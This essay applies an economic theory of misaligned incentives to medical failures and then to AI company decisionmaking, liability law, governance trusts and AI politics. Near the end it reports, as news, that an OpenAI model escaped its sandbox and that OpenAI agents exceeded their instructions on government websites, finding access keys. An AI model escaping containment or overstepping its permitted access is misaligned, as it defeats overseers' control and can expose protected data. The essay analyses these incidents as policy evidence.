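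Research on mixed oils has not settled the question. In 2024, Abrams, Ernst and colleagues reported a randomised, blinded trial of an emulsion containing some fish oil (*Safety and Efficacy of a Composite Lipid Emulsion with Fish Oil*). During the first 28 days, 2 of 83 infants on the mixture and 3 of 78 on soybean oil developed confirmed high bilirubin. With so few cases, the mixture's true effect could be anything from cutting the risk by nine-tenths to nearly quadrupling it. Average bilirubin was lower with the mixture, and by day 84 the counts were 2 on the mixture and 9 on soybean oil. Fish oil probably helps infants who already have the liver disease, but the 2025 review *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease* advises against pure fish oil for patients without it.

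Any doctor could have reduced the soybean oil without asking the FDA or Fresenius, but the fear was that infants would run short of essential fats. *Intravenous Lipid Emulsions in the Prevention and Treatment of Liver Disease* (Rochling, 2021) describes a study by Puder's team in which 35 infants received roughly 1 gram a day and none developed a measurable deficiency. Guthrie and Burrin still think the risk rules out a lower dose as a long-term solution. If a lower dose would have spared many of the infants, some of the harm came from doctors not knowing what to do, and rewarding Fresenius better would not have prevented that harm.

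### Central-line infections

Before he took up infant feeding, Yudkowsky's usual medical example was infections from central lines, tubes that doctors run into a large vein near the heart. He says these infections killed 60,000 Americans a year and made another 200,000 ill, at an average cost of $50,000 each, or $10 billion in all. A five-item checklist, with steps as simple as washing your hands before touching the line, cut infections by half or more. Cecie, the economist in his dialogue, says that nobody had a financial incentive to reduce the deaths.

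Hospitals may even have had a financial incentive not to prevent complications. In *Relationship Between Occurrence of Surgical Complications and Hospital Finances*, Eappen, Lane, Rosenberg and colleagues (2013) examined 34,256 surgical patients at 12 hospitals in the southern United States. They subtracted the costs that varied with treatment from what the hospital received for each patient. By this measure, a privately insured patient who had a complication brought in about $39,000 more than one who didn't, because insurers paid for the additional care. Under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, the difference was about $1,700. The true gain from complications is smaller than these figures, because a full hospital could give the bed to another paying patient. Still, spending money to prevent complications might well have reduced a hospital's income.

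In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain infections that patients caught there. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman, Soumerai and colleagues, 2012) followed 398 hospitals before and after the change. Central-line infections were already falling by nearly 5 percent a quarter, and they kept falling at the same pace. If money had been the main obstacle, the decline should have accelerated.

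One defence of the mechanism is that hospitals lost very little, since many of these patients had other complications that kept the payment high. From October 2014, Medicare imposed a heavier penalty, withholding 1 percent of its payments to the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals. *Changes in Hospital Safety Following Penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Sankaran, Sukul, Nuliyalu and colleagues, 2019) compared hospitals just on either side of the cutoff and found no clear improvement in those that were penalised. This comparison could have missed an effect of the threat of a penalty, because every hospital faced that threat.

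Yudkowsky reports that central-line infections eventually fell by 43 percent nationwide. In a footnote, he cites a suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman that the Affordable Care Act, which tied hospital payments to infection rates, was probably a factor. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that central-line infections in intensive care had already fallen from 43,000 in 2001 to 18,000 in 2009, the year before Congress passed the law.

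Something else must have started the decline, and the best candidate is the checklist and the way hospitals introduced it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham, Berenholtz and colleagues, 2006) describes its use across Michigan. Staff regularly received their own unit's infection figures and could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Within 18 months the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4. The project had no control group, and rates were falling elsewhere too, so the checklist may not explain the whole drop.

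The case only partly fits Yudkowsky's first cause. Lack of reward helps explain why hospitals were slow to look for a remedy, but giving them a financial stake made little measurable difference. Medicare also penalised the hospital and not the doctor who inserted the line. And a hospital can reduce its penalties by recording fewer infections without preventing any, which is a common problem with paying for results.

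### Anaesthesia

Anaesthetists are the book's example of doctors who did improve. Cecie says they cut their patients' death rate by a factor of 100 after they began tracking outcomes and adopted simple monitoring standards. In a footnote, Yudkowsky quotes the law professors David Hyman and Charles Silver, who argue in *You Get What You Pay For* (2001) that lawsuits were a large part of the reason.

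By the 1950s, anaesthesia reportedly killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate then barely moved for more than two decades. It fell again after a 1978 article treated the deaths as a problem of human error that better systems could prevent. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists issued standards based on that idea. Anaesthetists had a personal interest in following the standards, because patients often sued when an anaesthetic went wrong, and an anaesthetist who had ignored the standards was much more likely to be held liable.

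Hyman and Silver name other causes. There was usually only one anaesthetist in the room, so patients knew whom to blame, and they had no continuing relationship with that doctor to make them hesitate. Researchers studied anaesthetic safety extensively during the decades when the death rate stayed flat, so the profession did not lack information. Hyman and Silver think anaesthetists had got used to a death rate that was excellent by medical standards, and regarded each death as a misfortune that nobody could have prevented.

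Patients could sue before 1978 too, so the threat of a lawsuit alone can't explain the timing. The standards made the threat more useful because a court could now consider what the anaesthetist had done, and not just whether the patient had died. In Holmström's model, this kind of additional information makes it possible to reward effort without punishing bad luck. New equipment arrived in the same years, notably the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that warns when a patient's blood is low on oxygen.

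The improvement was probably smaller than a hundredfold. Robert Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?*, put anaesthetic deaths at about 1 in 13,000, an improvement of between 1.3 and 13 times on Hyman and Silver's earlier range.

Even so, anaesthesia is better evidence for the mechanism than hospital infections are. A malpractice suit names the doctor who was watching the patient, and that doctor could reduce the risk during the next operation.

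## AI companies and their regulators

AI companies are a hard case for Yudkowsky's first cause because the people in charge have a stake in the outcome. An anaesthetist who makes a fatal mistake may face a lawsuit, but the head of a company whose AI killed everyone would die too. Company leaders also know about the danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned that AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL.

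### A stake that is too small

Suppose that going ahead with a new model carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, and count each life as worth $10 million, which is roughly what US agencies use when they decide how much to spend on safety. The decider's own expected loss is

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

and the expected loss to all 8 billion people is

8 billion × $100,000 = $800 trillion

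or about seven years of the world's output. In the decision rule, the benefit B of stopping is $800 trillion, but the decider's share s is one eight-billionth. The personal cost c of stopping can be far larger than $100,000. Reuters put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A founder who owned 1 percent of such a company (an invented stake) would have $15 billion, and a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost that founder $1.5 billion. Yudkowsky's book does not contain this calculation, which only applies his definition to a new case.

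Most people would want much more than $100,000 to accept a 1 percent chance of dying, particularly if their children would die too. The $10 million figure comes from what people on ordinary incomes accept in exchange for taking very small risks. A founder who already has $15 billion has little use for another $1.5 billion, and might turn it down out of self-interest. But people also take such risks for things other than money. Very roughly one in a hundred people who try to climb Everest die there, and being first to build a powerful AI is at least as glamorous.

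Self-interest also becomes a worse guide as the risk gets smaller. If a founder values their family's lives at $1 billion in total, a 1 in 100,000 risk costs the founder $10,000, which is easy to ignore, even though it costs the world $800 billion.

A founder may also go ahead because they think the risk is far below 1 percent, or that AI will bring enormous benefits. By the arithmetic above, a 1 percent risk is worth taking if AI is worth more than $100,000 to the average person. Changing the founder's incentives would not correct these beliefs, but people tend to believe what suits them. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, describes a Silicon Valley bubble where people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". One rough check is to ask equally well-informed people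 who have nothing to gain whether they agree.

Companies may also doubt that stopping alone would help. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, talked to his staff in September 2026 about a voluntary pause that rival companies would join. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does.

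Suppose five companies each contribute a fifth of the 1 percent risk. A head who stops alone gains $20,000 in personal safety, and one who stops along with the other four gains $100,000. A head who cares only about the $1.5 billion would refuse to stop in either case, which makes this an example of Yudkowsky's first cause. A head who would agree to a joint stop but not to a lone one is in a bad Nash equilibrium. A head who valued everybody's life equally would stop even alone, because removing a fifth of the risk is worth $160 trillion to the world. The exception is if customers and researchers would move to the other four companies and leave the total risk at 1 percent. How company heads respond to the offer of a binding rule for everyone is therefore better evidence of their motives than what they do by themselves.

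### Making companies pay for near misses

If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, its calculation of costs and benefits would match society's. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary damages can't achieve this, because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

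After an extinction there would be no one to sue and no court, but liability also stops deterring companies in much smaller disasters. In Noema magazine, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so it would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that point. At $10 million per death, damages for 150,000 deaths would equal the entire value of a $1.5 trillion company.

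Weil's answer is to collect the money earlier, through punitive damages in cases where a company causes a smaller harm that it can pay for. To take invented numbers, suppose a careless practice has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The expected harm is a millionth of $10 trillion, or $10 million. The same practice has a 1 percent chance of causing a minor accident of the same kind. If courts add $1 billion to the damages whenever the minor accident happens, the company can expect to pay

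0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

which equals the harm it could never have paid for afterwards. It now has a reason to change the practice before anything goes wrong.

Weil also wants strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the company was careless. The law already applies this rule to some dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from blasting, where the person responsible must pay for harm even after taking reasonable precautions.

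The plan depends on near misses happening. A commenter on Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, worried that companies would prevent the small accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. Holmström and Milgrom found the same problem with rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure. Weil agreed that the danger was real. He would have courts set the highest damages for accidents closely tied to the larger risk, so that a company could avoid those damages only by reducing both the accidents and the larger risk. Courts would need to know a lot about AI to do this well.

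A company can also pay only so much, even in advance. At $10 million a life, killing everyone would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. If a company worth $1.5 trillion were certain to have a near miss first, the threat of losing everything would match the expected harm only for extinction risks up to about 1 in 53,000. At a 1 percent risk, the damages would be more than 500 times the company's value. Weil's proposal therefore works best for risks that are already small, or for disasters well short of extinction. He would also require companies to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. This would put an insurer's money at stake too, but insurers can also go bankrupt.

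Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability a smaller role, mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is a reply to them.

Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that American law generally requires proof of negligence and tightly limits punitive damages. He was still presenting his framework as a proposal in a talk that Harvard College listed for 27 February 2026. The European Union has gone somewhat further. Its revised product liability directive covers software and does not require proof of negligence, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. But the directive provides for compensation, not punitive damages, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

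### Giving power to people without shares

A company can also take the decision away from those who would profit. A trustee who owns no shares would bear one eight-billionth of the harm from a catastrophe and, if AI's benefits are evenly spread, receive one eight-billionth of those. The trustee's net benefit is then society's net benefit divided by 8 billion, so the two have the same sign. The $100,000 that was negligible beside a founder's $1.5 billion is enough to determine the trustee's choice.

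This argument closely resembles Maskin and Tirole's case for judges, and it assumes that trustees know what is happening and that others will obey them.

OpenAI's nonprofit board tested the second assumption on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but investors objected, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Many of those employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees with a large stake in the company could not outvote the board, but they could leave it with almost no staff.

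An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. So we can't tell from the episode whether staff would have revolted against a board that was stopping a dangerous model.

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the corporation and can appoint or remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. In ordinary cases, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough.

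The foundation is not quite a decisionmaker without a financial stake, because its wealth rises with the company's. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that on that board it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets them elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing companies make before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1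 percent of the general vote.

According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust in practice elects four of the seven directors and the founders' share determines the other three. The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Existing trustees choose new ones, and each serves a one-year term that the trust can renew indefinitely. Founders helped pick the first trustees. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

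The trust has a majority of only one seat, and it does not fully control one of the four seats. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and send the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI suggests that employees might side with management, since employees usually own shares too.

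Outsiders have little power to enforce the arrangement. Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that shareholders must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year before they can sue over the trust's terms. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that would take about $100 billion of stock. The chief executive and another officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. But the board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI makes the risk unavoidable. It is sensible to involve disinterested people here, because a company in a race would find this argument the most tempting.

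The founders have also reduced their own stake by promising to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If the founder in the earlier example made the same promise, $300 million of the $1.5 billion loss would come out of money the founder meant to keep, which is still 3,000 times $100,000.

### What the companies have done

An AI company may stop voluntarily even when its decisionmakers don't personally gain from it, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the pause to early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale.

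The second pause came after OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports that in one incident the agents found keys that gave access to Department of Education data but collected only public information. OpenAI said it would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October.

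The pauses are only modest evidence against the simplest version of the mechanism. Politicians were already pressing AI companies to slow down, and former researchers' warnings had spread widely, so OpenAI had a private reason to look responsible (r in the decision rule). It was also so short of computing capacity in September that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, so idle training chips may have been less of a sacrifice than usual. An eleven-day pause is also short. Sharma proposes that boards plan for a 90-day delay to find out whether they could afford one.

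Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A bad equilibrium and a poor incentive would explain this equally well. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in its filing, treats AI that improves itself as central to its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. That is plausible, because a company selling shares has a reason to reassure investors. Anthropic's creation of the trust is better evidence of good intentions, because it gave away real power, but the trust has not yet faced an expensive decision in public.

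### Regulators, legislators and voters

Governments could make all AI companies stop at the same time, which would remove the excuse that rivals would carry on. But officials and legislators are decisionmakers too, and Yudkowsky applies his theory to them. He explains bad laws mainly through elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins. A vote for a third candidate is wasted, so people back whichever of two parties they dislike less, and politicians learn little about what those voters want on particular issues. His example is the law behind the FDA, and he doesn't extend the explanation to AI rules in that dialogue.

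Economists add that companies often get their way partly because each has far more at stake in a rule than any one member of the public. Suppose a safety rule would cost three companies $10 billion each and be worth $200 to each of 300 million Americans. The country would gain $60 billion and lose $30 billion, so it should adopt the rule. But each company would spend heavily to stop it, while hardly anyone would give up a weekend to campaign for $200. Officials would then hear mostly from the companies, which also employ many of the people who understand the technology and may later offer the officials jobs. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator serves the industry it oversees.

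The US elections of November 2026 did not go as this theory would predict. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), AI-focused campaign groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, while those favouring safety or opposing the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. Two of the populist groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Local voters decided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres.

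The industry could draw on a few very large donors. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to its main network, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. These gifts alone come to nearly three times what the industry's side had spent by 6 November. Unspent money can still influence legislators who fear that a group will use it against them next time. The network favours a single federal law that would override the states' laws, and it argues that regulation protects established firms and helps China. Brockman's gift therefore seems at odds with Altman's talk of a joint pause, although the gift was personal and a federal law could in principle be strict.

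The election results are hard to interpret because Democrats won almost everywhere, so some of the 11 candidates would probably have lost anyway. Commentators also disagree about how much AI mattered. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI, but Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside some local contests. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though a voter can call an issue major and still vote for the party they always support.

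Ballot measures are clearer evidence, because people vote on a single question without having to accept the rest of a party's programme. This avoids the problem Yudkowsky describes. But a data centre affects the people who live near it, so their interest is concentrated too. Their votes don't show that the public will organise against a small risk spread over everyone.

Whether officials suffer more for allowing harm or for losing growth probably depends on the harm. People notice a local nuisance and know whom to blame. Growth that never happened is harder to see, just as patients rarely learn about a drug that nobody approved. The ballot measures fit this pattern, since voters were willing to put a good deal of investment at risk. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned after the election that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned US data centre expansion.

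The imbalance is reversed for extinction, because nobody would be left to punish the official who allowed it. An official who prevented extinction would have trouble proving it, while opponents could point to the companies that moved abroad. Smaller AI disasters fall in between, and an official who expects one before the next election has a strong reason to act. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely.
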